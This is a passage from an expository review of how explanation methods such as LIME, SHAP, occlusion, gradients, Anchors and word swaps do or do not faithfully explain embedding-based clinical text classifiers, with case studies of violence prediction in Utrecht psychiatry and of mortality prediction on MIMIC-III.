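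A classifier does need larger weights to separate words that are close together, though. The gap between their scores is $w\cdot(v_{agitated}-v_{calm})$, which can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between the words. The distance here is 0.28, so weights of length 10 can produce a gap of at most 2.8, which is what the contrast classifier achieves. If the two words were at right angles, weights of length 2 would be enough to produce that gap. Training often penalises large weights, so a classifier may not learn a small contrast unless doing so greatly improves its fit to the labels.

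In the extreme case, two texts have the same vector, and no classifier that takes the vectors as input can separate them. For example, "denies pain, reports insomnia" and "reports pain, denies insomnia" have the same best paragraph vector. A faithful explanation is still possible, and it would state that the output didn't depend on which of the two symptoms the patient denied.

Real embeddings do seem to contain something like the second number. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a classifier made of many decision trees to tell synonyms from antonyms, given only the pretrained vectors of the two words. They used 65,292 pairs for training and 14,788 for testing, and no word appeared in both sets. Accuracy was 65% to 67% with GloVe and word2vec and 73% with fastText. When they first trained a small network to pull synonyms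 together and push antonyms apart, accuracy rose to between 75% and 88%. The network had seen none of the test words, so the vectors themselves must contain some of the information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms.

Samenko and colleagues don't report how many of the test pairs were synonyms, so it's hard to know how much better 65% is than guessing. The network also made some errors that are relevant to a ward, placing *wakefulness* far from *sleeplessness*, which the data listed as its synonym, and *receive* close to *give*. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) takes a similar approach and also needs only ready-made vectors, with no further text.

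A simpler result from Samenko and colleagues is closer to what a clinical classifier does. Logistic regression on unaltered fastText vectors classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 86% accuracy. Words of praise and blame are close together in such embeddings, so a classifier that could use only what they share would do much worse.

### Naming a vector by its neighbours

A list of the words nearest to a note's vector can't faithfully explain both the contrast classifier and the topic classifier, because the list doesn't use their weights and so is the same for both. For example, if a note has the same vector as *agitated*, the list includes *calm* whichever classifier is being explained.

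A better way to name what the classifier uses is to run every word in the vocabulary through it and list the words with the highest and lowest scores, because that list depends on the classifier. *Agitated* would be near the top and *calm* near the bottom for the contrast classifier, while the two would be next to each other for the topic classifier. However, the extreme words may be rare ones that never occurred in the training notes, and a nonlinear classifier may treat a single word very differently from a whole note.

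Pictures of the embedding space have the same weakness as lists of neighbours. Huang, Long and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 studies published from 2018 to 2022 in *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare*. Four of the studies used t-SNE, which plots vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep close ones together, and the reviewers count these plots as explanations. A plot in which *agitated* and *calm* overlap fairly represents the embedding, but it could accompany either classifier.

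### Deleting words

The most direct way to find out what a word did is to take it out. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a blank marker and measures how far the output falls:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many random combinations of words, runs the classifier on each version, and fits a linear model to the outputs. A word's score is its coefficient in that model. SHAP instead averages the effect of adding the word to every possible set $S$ of the other words:

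$$\phi_i = \sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

A note has too many such sets to try them all, so programs sample them. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 altered versions of each text for both LIME and SHAP in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*.

Suppose a note contains the phrase "not agitated" and the classifier's output is 0.3. The output rises to 0.8 without *not*, and falls to 0.2 without *agitated* or without both words. Occlusion gives *agitated* 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and *not* 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. SHAP also counts each word's effect when the other is missing, so it gives *agitated* 0.35 and *not* −0.25. Neither set of scores is wrong; they differ because occlusion measures the effect of removing a word from this note, while SHAP averages over several versions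 of the note.

None of these calculations uses the distances between vectors. Relatedness affects the classifier's outputs, and deletion measures that effect directly, so it can expose cues that no list of neighbours would suggest. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted messages into Christian and atheist. LIME identified the word *Posting*, part of the email header, which appeared in 21.6% of the training messages but in only two of the Christian ones. This finding does not depend on whether *Posting* is related to atheism in an embedding.

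Deletion has a different weakness, because the shortened texts can be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated family of changes to the input. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, how those changes affect the output, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. Ordinary deletion does not meet the training requirement.

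### What a highlighted word leaves open

Tying faithfulness to a family of changes also helps explain how a correct attribution can mislead. If we delete *agitated* by setting its vector to zero, the contrast classifier's score falls by 1.4 and the topic classifier's by 9.9. By this measure *agitated* raised the score in both cases, and a display that highlights the most important words would look the same for both classifiers. The highlight is faithful with respect to deletion, because deleting the word does lower the score. But the clinician can't tell from it what would happen if the note had said *calm*.

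The topic classifier detected only that somebody had written about the patient's level of agitation, which staff may do more often for patients who worry them. Most readers who see *agitated* highlighted will assume, without noticing, that the classifier found the patient to be agitated, because they know what the word means. The explanation is plausible because the highlighted word is the one a psychiatrist would have picked.

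*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes judging an explanation by whether people who have seen it can correctly predict the model's output on new inputs. A clinician who has seen *agitated* highlighted would expect a lower score for a note that says *calm*. That prediction would be right for the contrast classifier and wrong for the topic classifier.

In their own example, LIME gives *not* a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", which is correct for that sentence. A reader who concludes that *not* generally makes a review more positive will be wrong about most other sentences. A clinician could make the same mistake with a score for *no*.

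### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when each number in a word's vector changes very slightly. To get one score per word, a common method multiplies every number by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$R_i = \sum_{k} x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so this gives *agitated* 1.4 with the contrast classifier and 9.9 with the topic classifier. These are the same values that deletion gives, so the same ambiguity remains.

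The gradient contains more information before the program adds everything up. Replacing *agitated* with *calm* changes the vector by (0, −0.28). Multiplying that change by the gradient gives −2.8 for the contrast classifier and 0 for the topic classifier, which estimates the effect of the swap without running either classifier again. The estimate is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network, the gradient describes tiny steps to points that don't correspond to any word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects to gradient methods for a similar reason, which is that sensitivity to tiny changes need not match the effect of changes the size a person would make.

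### Replacing words by their neighbours

Anchors avoids blanks by replacing words, and this is where relatedness enters an explanation method directly. An anchor is a set of words that practically guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the rest of the text. Formally, a set $A$ is an anchor for the text $x$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z|A)}\big[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big]\ge\tau$$

Here $z$ is an altered text that still contains the words in $A$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95, so at least 95% of the altered texts must keep the original label. The method replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words more often the closer they are to the original in an embedding. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair *not* and *bad*, which conveys their combined effect better than two separate scores would.

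How strict the 95% requirement is depends on the neighbours. Suppose a classifier flags a note only if it contains *agitated* or a synonym, and we want to know whether *agitated* belongs in the anchor. If 4 in 100 altered notes have *calm* in that position and the others have *agitated* or *restless*, the label stays the same in 96% of cases, so the method would leave *agitated* out even though the classifier depends on it completely. If 30 in 100 have *calm*, the label stays the same in only 70%, and the method has to include *agitated*. Having antonyms among the neighbours therefore helps here, but only by accident, and the finished anchor doesn't show which replacements the program tried.

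*Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a worked example from the software company Seldon, shows how much the replacements matter. Its classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, classified this sentence as negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification".

| What replaces the other words | Anchor | Share keeping the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
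| A blank marker | *flashy* | 0.99 |
| One of the 100 nearest words | *exercise*, *vapid* | 0.99 |
| One of the 20 nearest words, favouring the closest | *exercise*, *flashy* | 1.00 |
| A language model's guesses, all at once | *exercise*, *flashy*, *opaque* | 0.95 |
| A language model's guesses, one at a time | *flashy*, *exercise*, *vapid* | 0.96 |

The sentence and the classifier are the same in every row. The classifier doesn't use embeddings, so any confusion between related words comes from the explanation method. The replacements for *opaque* included *thick*, *blue* and *gorgeous* from the embedding, and *accessible*, practically an antonym, from the language model. Some of the variation may also come from random sampling, since the example shows only one run of each version.

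According to the documentation of Alibi, the software library behind the example, another limitation is that the anchor can be empty when one label is much more common than the other, because nearly every altered text keeps the common label. This could easily happen with violence classifiers, since violent incidents were fairly rare in the Utrecht data.

### Nearest documents and pairs of words

A program can explain a classifier's label by showing the clinician an earlier note that the classifier represents similarly, instead of highlighting words. This explanation is faithful by construction if the classifier labels a note by copying the labels of its nearest neighbours. For any other classifier, the explanation's faithfulness depends on which vectors the program compares.

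Raaijmakers, Sappelli and Kraaij (2017), in *Investigating the interpretability of hidden layers in deep text mining*, studied a network with five hidden layers. They represented each text as the sum of its word2vec vectors and, at every layer, looked for the training text with the most similar activations. For an Amazon review that began "I'm very disappointed", the nearest text at the first layer was "I am very pleased with my purchase". At the second layer it was another satisfied customer's review, and from the third layer on it was "very disappointed".

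The first layer is still close to the embedding, where *pleased* and *disappointed* are neighbours. By the third layer, the network has moved the two reviews apart, because it was trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A similar document from a late layer should therefore be better evidence of what the classifier treats as alike than one from the embedding. This is only one example, and Raaijmakers and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal and still in need of human evaluation. Choosing among layers by similarity of wording can also still return a review with the opposite sentiment. When they searched all five layers for the neighbour whose text was closest to the input according to word2vec, the result for a complaint about an overcooked burger was "Damn good steak".

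The measure they used, Word Mover's Distance, is itself a way to explain why two documents count as close. It pairs the words of one document with the words of the other so that the total distance between paired words is as small as possible:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

$T_{ij}$ is the share of word $i$ that the program matches with word $j$, and the shares of each word must add up to its relative frequency in the document. For "patient agitated overnight" and "patient calm overnight", the identical words are matched at a distance of 0. *Agitated* is matched with *calm* at a distance of 0.28, and each word makes up a third of its note, so the total distance is about 0.09.

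Averaged word vectors allow a similar breakdown of the cosine. If the notes have word vectors $v_i$ and $u_j$, with averages $\bar v$ and $\bar u$ over $n$ and $m$ words, then

$$\cos(\bar v,\bar u)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{v_i\cdot u_j}{n\,m\,|\bar v|\,|\bar u|}$$

Breaking a similarity score into word pairs lets a clinician see the confusion between related words, though it doesn't remove it. A clinician who is told only that two notes are 96% similar learns very little. If the display also shows that *agitated* counted as a close match for *calm*, or for *insomnia*, the clinician can discount the score. However, the pairs explain only the similarity between the notes, not what a separate classifier did with either one.

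### What recent tests on clinical text found

Few researchers have checked whether explanations of medical text models are faithful. Only 3 of the 42 studies reviewed by Huang and colleagues evaluated their explanations at all, and *Reverse Probing* (2026) still calls evaluating faithfulness for individual words of clinical text an open problem. Most existing tests delete the highlighted text, or keep only that text, and check how the model's output changes.

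Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict long hospital stays from 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. For 20 of the summaries, they removed LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time. The first one or two removals usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, while random removals had a weaker effect. After the third or fourth word, further removals had little effect. LIME therefore identified the most important words, but the rest of a top-ten list deserves little attention.

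They also found that the lists contained many words they regard as uninformative, such as *and*, *Your* and *no*. That seems right for *and*, but *no* can reverse a clinical finding. Still, a high score for *no* doesn't show which finding the word ruled out.

In a further experiment, Miok and colleagues made 500 versions of an invented note by masking random words, and the classifier still gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these was little more than scattered words such as *diabetes*, *pain* and *nitroglycerin*. Miok and colleagues see this as a flaw in methods that delete words, because the explanation depends partly on the classifier's output for nonsense. The result may also describe the classifier correctly, since it perhaps needs only a few topic words to predict a long stay. Deleting words can't by itself show which interpretation is right.

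One possible improvement is to delete only words with medical content. In *TT-XAI* (2025), restricting LIME to keywords and clinical terms lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.742 to 0.668 on 20 patients with long stays. A smaller area means that the prediction falls faster as the top words are deleted. If the restricted version removed several words of a medical phrase at once, some of the gain would come from deleting more text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem in its own comparisons by having every type of explanation remove the same number of words.

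Faithfulness and plausibility differed clearly in two studies. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. When the best of three programs received only the 200 words with the highest attention weights, 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set. So these words contained much of the information the program used. But they were a very poor match for the evidence that medical professionals marked, with an F1 of at most 8.8 out of 100. Passages chosen by the language model Gemini 2 Flash scored up to 37.3.

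Length explains part of that gap. The professionals marked only about 13 words per code on average, so a selection of 200 words was bound to contain many they hadn't marked. More importantly, Gemini didn't assign the codes. Its passages may be good evidence for a diagnosis, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the coding programs relied on them. A hospital that displayed Gemini's passages next to another program's codes would be offering a plausible explanation without knowing whether it was faithful.

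Another complication is that the same program's precision dropped relatively little when Li and colleagues removed the words with the most attention. They suggest that the program can extract enough information from the remaining text. Clinical notes repeat information, so a word that matters to the prediction can appear unimportant when it is removed, because a second mention provides the same information.

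Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, used 99,125 passages that cancer data specialists had marked as evidence for where a tumour originated. The passages made up about 4% of the pathology reports. Removing them from the training reports barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 90.0% with one model design and fell from 88.5% to 88.1% with another. Models trained only on the passages reached 78.0% and 80.1%, respectively.

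This is good evidence that a model can learn the task without the text a specialist finds most convincing. It is weaker evidence about what any particular model relied on, because Metzner and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of text and tested each one on complete reports.

Different attribution methods also pick out different words. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two gradient methods on a model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. The average overlap between two methods' top-20 lists (shared words divided by distinct words across both lists) was 0.27, which corresponds to eight or nine shared words out of 20. This figure is rough because they used only one abstract per category. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, as the scores for "not agitated" showed.

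In the same study, an attribution exposed an error caused by relatedness. The model put an abstract about the safety of outpatient lung biopsies in the cancer category, and SHAP traced this almost entirely to the word *biopsy*. A biopsy is thematically related to cancer but isn't a type of cancer, so a doctor who sees the word highlighted can tell that something is wrong. The doctor couldn't tell this from seeing *agitated* highlighted.

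Tests outside text favour some explanation methods over others, but it's unclear how far their results apply to text. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found integrated gradients more faithful than LIME and SHAP on measurements recorded over time. A missing measurement is quite different from a missing word, so I wouldn't use this result to choose a method for clinical notes.

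Cosine similarity can also be used to evaluate explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests language models that give clinical advice. It deletes text and checks whether the answer changes, which doesn't depend on embeddings, but it measures the stability of a model's explanations by the average cosine similarity between their sentence vectors. Two explanations that differ only in whether the patient has a fever could therefore count as very stable.

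### A swap test

Deleting *agitated* shows that the word affected the classifier's output. To find out what information the classifier used from the word, we can replace it and compare the outputs. Three replacements are enough to separate the main possibilities: a synonym such as *restless*, an antonym such as *calm*, and an adjective for a co-occurring symptom, such as *sleepless*.

Suppose *agitated* raises a patient's predicted risk of violence. The table shows what should happen to the prediction.

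| What the classifier responds to | *restless* | *calm* | *sleepless* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact word *agitated* | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Agitation | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| Any mention of how calm or agitated the patient is | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Any symptom of distress | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Any description of the patient's state | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A classifier that ignores the word would also produce the last row, so the test needs a fourth condition in which the word is deleted. For the two invented classifiers, replacing *agitated* with *calm* is enough to tell them apart, because the swap changes the contrast classifier's output from 1.4 to −1.4 and leaves the topic classifier's at 9.9.

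Clinicians should choose the replacements, because a program that took them from the embedding's nearest neighbours would mix up the relations the test is meant to separate. The swap also has to cover every mention in the note, including forms such as *agitation*, or the remaining mentions may hide the effect. For a paragraph vector, the program has to compute the new vector several times, and a change counts only if it is larger than the random variation between runs.

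Real results will be less tidy than the table. *Restless* often describes sleep, so a small fall in the output after that swap may only mean that the synonym is imperfect. Some swaps will produce contradictory notes, such as one in which a calm patient needs a sedative, and the classifier may respond to the sedative. Swapping the word in many notes and averaging the changes would help with both problems. Swapping a few unrelated words would also help, by showing how much the output moves when nothing important has changed.

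The altered notes are mostly grammatical sentences of the kind nurses write, so the classifier's response to them is easier to trust than its response to text with missing words. But a result for *agitated* doesn't necessarily hold for *hypoxia* or *suicidal*. A classifier can learn to distinguish one pair of opposites but not another, for instance because the training notes described too few patients as *euthymic*.

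## What did explanations of clinical text classifiers built on embeddings show?

The explanations showed more about the records than about the patients. They helped show that some notes already revealed the outcome a classifier was meant to predict, and that the length of the notes mattered on a psychiatric ward. A clinician could easily have drawn wrong conclusions about an individual patient from them, because one list of words didn't come from the classifier and another contained words nobody had written about the patient.

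### Words that go with violence

Menger, Scheepers and Spruit (2018), in *Comparing Deep Learning and Classical Machine Learning Approaches*, tried to predict violence from the notes of 2,521 admissions to the psychiatry department in Utrecht. They paired four ways of representing text with six kinds of classifier. The best pair was paragraph vectors with a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's notes in order, and its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.788. The same network reached 0.771 when given only a record of which common terms occurred. Each figure had a standard deviation of 0.018, so the advantage of paragraph vectors was no larger than the noise.

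In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) trained support vector machines on paragraph vectors of clinical notes from 3,189 admissions in Utrecht and 3,253 at a psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. The classifiers used the notes available 24 hours after admission to predict whether staff would report a violent incident during the rest of the first four weeks. The researchers also applied each hospital's classifier to the other hospital's admissions.

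| Tested in | AUC when trained in Utrecht | AUC when trained in Rotterdam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utrecht | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| Rotterdam | 0.643 | 0.764 |

Each classifier had evidently learned something specific to its own hospital, perhaps about the patients or about how the staff write. At the reported cut-off, the Utrecht classifier flagged 285 admissions, and the patient became violent in 97 of them. It missed another 193 admissions in which the patient became violent. About two thirds of the explanations for flagged admissions would therefore have explained false alarms.

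Menger and colleagues also published a list of words associated with violence, from a separate analysis. For each of the 1,000 most frequent terms, they used a chi-squared test to check whether violence was more or less common in admissions whose notes contained the term. They measured the strength and direction of each association with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for no association and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. In Utrecht, *agressief* (aggressive) scored 0.17, *boos* (angry) 0.16, *deur* (door) 0.14 and *somber* (dejected) −0.14.

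These are weak associations, although all four have P values below 0.001. For two yes-or-no variables and $N$ admissions,

$$\chi^2 = N \cdot \mathrm{MCC}^2$$

so *agressief* gets a chi-squared value of about 3,189 × 0.17², or 92, when 10.8 is enough for a P value of 0.001 before correcting for the number of terms. Most of the significance comes from the number of admissions. The test also treats admissions as independent, though some patients had several.

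The list would have been the same if Menger and colleagues had trained a different classifier, or none. They write that the terms "do not directly explain model behavior", and an online supplement to their article explores explainability separately. A reader who sees *aggressive* and *angry* a page after an AUC of 0.797 will probably assume that the classifier relied on them, which may be true but can't be determined from the chi-squared test.

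The words are also easy to misread as facts about patients. *Deur* puzzled readers until a later study of the same department suggested an explanation: patients often hit objects without hurting anyone. *Ibs*, which the article translates as "arrest", is the Dutch abbreviation for an emergency compulsory admission, so it describes a patient's legal status, not a symptom. *Somber* may have a negative score because Utrecht had a ward for mood disorders where violence was less common. If so, a dejected patient on another ward would be no less likely to be violent than anyone else.

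### Did the vectors use negations?

Menger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that paragraph vectors can use "word order and the context of words such as negations". If that were true of their classifier, a clinician could assume that "not aggressive" and "aggressive" affected the score differently. They reported no test of this in the article, and cited the 2018 comparison for the benefit of paragraph vectors over word counts.

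That comparison didn't test negation either. Paragraph vectors did slightly better overall, but the word counts covered only the 1,000 most frequent terms, while the paragraph vectors could use a much larger vocabulary. That difference in vocabulary could easily explain the small gain.

The text preparation makes the claim more doubtful. In 2018, Menger and colleagues removed stop words (very common words) from every representation, but they don't say which ones. The standard Dutch list in NLTK, the software they used to split text into sentences, includes *niet* (not), *geen* (no) and *zonder* (without). They removed stop words "as a single token", which suggests that a pair such as *niet agressief* (not aggressive) could remain in the word counts. If so, the simpler method retained more information about negation than the embeddings did.

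In the follow-up study, Mosteiro and colleagues removed NLTK's default Dutch stop words, including *niet* (not), before training doc2vec. This turns both "patiënt is agressief" and "patiënt is niet agressief" into "patient agressief", so no later step can distinguish them. Verbs such as *ontkent* (denies) remain, but they have only a weak effect on a paragraph vector, for the reasons given earlier.

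So the claim is false for *niet* and *geen* in the follow-up study and unsupported for the 2019 classifier. An easy test would be to add or delete *niet* in real notes and compare the predicted risks.

### Age, note length and five unnamed numbers

Mosteiro and colleagues examined a classifier directly. The features that most often ranked highly in their random forests were five unnamed numbers from the embeddings, the patient's age and the length of the notes.

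The software ranks each feature by how well the trees separate violent from non-violent periods in the training data when they split on it. The ranking covers the whole forest, so it can't explain why one patient got a high score. It also doesn't show whether high or low values of a feature are associated with violence, so Mosteiro and colleagues plotted age and note length for the two groups. The violent patients were younger on average and had longer notes.

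A feature can also rank high even if the forest would perform as well without it. The AUC was 0.782 both with the embeddings alone and after the researchers added age, note length and the other structured variables. Perhaps the embeddings already contained much of the same information. For instance, younger patients may have different diagnoses and treatments, which the notes would mention.

Note length is hard to interpret. The notes go back as far as four weeks before the admission period, so a patient recently transferred from another ward can have more of them. Staff may also write more about patients who worry them. In that case, the classifier's score partly reflects the staff's concern and could change if the hospital introduced a shorter form for nursing notes.

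The five embedding numbers are harder still to interpret, and Mosteiro and colleagues approached them indirectly. They trained another forest on the output of a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of 25 weighted word lists, and checked how often it agreed with the embedding classifier. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

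$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The result was 0.633, which suggests that topics and embeddings might capture similar information from the notes. If so, the readable topics might seem useful for explaining the embedding classifier.

A kappa of 0.633 isn't high enough for that. Suppose each classifier flags 20% of the admission periods. Chance agreement would be 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, so this kappa means that they agree on 88% of the periods. They disagree on about 500 of the 4,280, and nearly three in ten of the periods that one classifier flags are not flagged by the other. The topics couldn't explain those flags. Even where the two classifiers agree, they may do so for different reasons. The topic classifier also received age and note length, so some of the agreement may have nothing to do with topics if the embedding classifier received them too.

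### What counted as violence

Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2021) re-examined the same data in *Machine learning for violence risk assessment using Dutch clinical notes* and found a problem with the labels. A period counted as violent if staff had filed an incident report. The researchers searched the notes from the 3,855 "non-violent" periods for words such as *trap* (kick) and *geslagen* (hit), and found them in 1,663 (43%).

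Most of these notes did not describe an incident during the period. Many were about patients hitting objects, and others were about past or hypothetical events. But some clearly described violence that nobody had reported. Mosteiro and colleagues assume such cases are few, because staff and researchers use the incident reports often and would have noticed, but they say somebody should check.

The classifiers learned to predict incident reports, so even a perfectly faithful explanation shows what made a report likely. If some wards report shouting and others report only physical violence, the style of a ward's notes can predict a report even when it is unrelated to how dangerous the patient is.

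The 2021 study also tested BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, which reached an AUC of only about 0.66. BERTje can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the notes for a typical Utrecht admission in the 2019 study had about 2,100 words. The researchers had to cut or summarise the notes, so most of the text never reached the model. Current language models accept much longer texts, so this result doesn't show how well they would perform.

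The older classifiers did about as well as the Brøset Violence Checklist, a short questionnaire already in use on the wards. The checklist had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 on a different sample from the same department. The comparison is unfair to the checklist, because it is meant to predict violence over the next 24 hours and the researchers scored it on the next 27 days.

### What followed in Utrecht

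Menger, Spruit and Scheepers (2021), in *Kennisontwikkeling in de klinische psychiatrie* ("Developing knowledge in clinical psychiatry"), told Dutch psychiatrists that not every model provides enough justification for its estimate to discuss it in the consulting room. They added that more transparent models are usually less accurate. That may be true in general, but the Utrecht results don't suggest a large loss of accuracy. In 2020, the best classifier built on embeddings had an AUC of 0.792 and the one built on topics and structured variables had 0.785, a difference within the margin of error.

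Rijcken and colleagues later compared 17 topic models on the violence task. Others in the department turned to extracting named findings from the notes. *Information Extraction from Free Text for Aiding Transdiagnostic Psychiatry* describes software that Turner, Coenen and colleagues built for this, based on what clinicians said they needed. Turner's *PhD highlights poster, final EPI conference* (2024) lists rule-based context detection among the tools. Such rules are a common way to catch phrases like "no anxiety", so negation no longer has to be encoded in a paragraph vector.

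In later work with newer models, *Deep learning models can predict violence and threats against healthcare providers* reports an F1 score of 0.75 (out of 1) for predictions from notes three days before an incident. A model that used mostly structured data scored 0.72, and a psychiatry team that read the same documents scored 0.5. The study compared patients involved in incidents with a control group, so these scores may not hold on a ward where violence is rare.

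### Tracing a death prediction back to words

Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018), in *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, found a way to trace an embedding back to the words without looking up neighbours. They used the intensive-care database MIMIC-III and kept adult patients with a single hospital stay, 24,650 of them for training and 3,081 for testing. They joined each patient's notes into one text but left out the discharge reports, which would have shown whether the patient died.

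Their main embedding came from a stacked denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. "Denoising" means that some of the input is set to zero at random during training, so the network has to fill the gaps from the remaining words. "Stacked" means that the shorter list becomes the input to another autoencoder. The input was a list of 71,001 weighted word counts, and the output of the last layer was the patient's vector. A separate network then used this vector to predict death, type of diagnosis, type of procedure and the patient's gender.

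To find out which words mattered, Sushil and colleagues applied the chain rule across both networks. If $z_i$ is the weighted count of word $i$, $R_m$ is one number in the patient's vector and $o$ is the output, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_i} = \sum_m \frac{\partial o}{\partial R_m}\,\frac{\partial R_m}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose the vector has only two numbers. A small increase in *vasopressin* raises the first by 0.4 per unit and the second by 0.1. The output changes by 0.5 per unit of the first number and by −0.2 per unit of the second, so its sensitivity to *vasopressin* is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.18.

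For a group of $N$ patients, they squared the sensitivities, averaged them and took the square root, and then used the largest value over the possible outputs:

$$\phi_i = \max_k \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial o_k^{(j)}}{\partial z_i^{(j)}}\right)^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a word that raises the predicted probability of death can have the same score as a word that lowers it, even for a single patient. For one male patient, the five highest-scoring words for gender were *woman*, *female*, *she*, *man* and *he*. These words are all relevant to gender, but their scores don't show which of them indicate a man.

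### Why words absent from the notes came out on top

Sushil and colleagues published the top words for individual patients and marked the ones that didn't occur in the patient's notes. For death within 30 days and within a year, most of these words were absent from the notes. They conclude that the classifier used the absence of words as a clue, for example by using the lack of female terms as a sign that a patient was male.

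This is reasonable for gender, since adding *she* to a man's notes would probably change the output. But the measure would list absent words whether or not their absence was informative, because a sensitivity is the effect of slightly increasing a word's count, even from zero. For example, suppose a classifier's score is 2 × *morgue* + 1 × *fever*, and a patient's notes contain *fever* once and *morgue* not at all. The sensitivities are 2 for *morgue* and 1 for *fever*, so *morgue* ranks first. Multiplying each sensitivity by the word's count gives 0 for *morgue* and 1 for *fever*, which removes *morgue* from the list.

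A patient's notes use only a small part of the 71,001-word vocabulary, so absent words also have many more chances of a high sensitivity than present ones. The list for death within a year includes *magnevist* and *gadolinium*, both names for contrast agents used in MRI scans. Few intensive-care patients would have either word in their notes, so the absence of these words does little to predict whether a patient will die.

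Such a list could badly mislead a clinician. The one for death within 30 days includes *pacemaker*, and someone who saw it without the markings might conclude that the patient had a pacemaker, or that the classifier had detected one. The word's inclusion shows only that the output would change if *pacemaker* had a slightly higher count.

Later studies have mostly avoided the problem by scoring only the words in the text. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies by the difference between the input and a baseline, so with a baseline of zero counts, an absent word always scores zero. The method therefore can't show when a word's absence mattered, as it may have for gender.

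### Notes that already recorded the death

The table shows the AUCs for predicting death. "Concept codes" are codes for problems, treatments and tests from the UMLS medical vocabularies, each labeled by whether the notes described it as present or absent.

| What the classifier received | In hospital | Within 30 days of discharge | Within a year of discharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.794 |
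| Autoencoder vectors from word counts | 0.919 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Paragraph vectors | 0.920 | 0.768 | 0.813 |
| Autoencoder and paragraph vectors together | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Concept codes | 0.909 | 0.507 | 0.699 |
| Autoencoder vectors from concept codes | 0.901 | 0.783 | 0.802 |

The embeddings were clearly better than word counts at predicting death within 30 days, which happened to fewer than 4% of patients. Starting from a vector in which related words already have related effects probably helps when there are so few examples to learn from. The differences between embeddings and word counts were not statistically significant for predicting death within a year.

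Word counts did best at predicting death in hospital because the classifier could rely partly on notes that already recorded the death, even though discharge reports were excluded. The words most associated with the outcome included *autopsy*, *expired* and *funeral*. The classifier would therefore be less useful for warning a hospital while a patient was still alive than its AUC of 0.946 suggests. Examining the words was useful here because it exposed a flaw in the test that the score had hidden.

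Sushil and colleagues also compared the top ten words for two patients who died. With word counts, eight of the ten words were the same for both patients, including *expired*, *autopsy* and *morgue*, so the lists described the classifier rather than the individual patients. With the autoencoder's vectors, the two lists had no words in common. One included *vasopressin*, *dopamine* and *dnr* (do not resuscitate), and the classifier correctly predicted that patient's death. The other included *cad* (coronary artery disease), *cabg* (a bypass operation) and *pre-op*, and the classifier was wrong.

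*Vasopressin* and *dopamine* are drugs that doctors give when blood pressure is dangerously low. A physician would find them convincing as signs of severe illness, and they may well be. But a reader shouldn't infer that the drugs contributed to the death, or that stopping them would lower the risk.

For one patient with a digestive disease, the top words for the type of diagnosis included *previous*, *rhythm*, *sinus* and *tracing*. They come from a stock phrase in heart-trace reports, "Sinus rhythm. Compared to the previous tracing", which appeared often in that patient's notes. The words make no sense as evidence of a digestive disease. They are related only because they occur in the same phrase, and the autoencoder captured that relation even though its only input was word counts.

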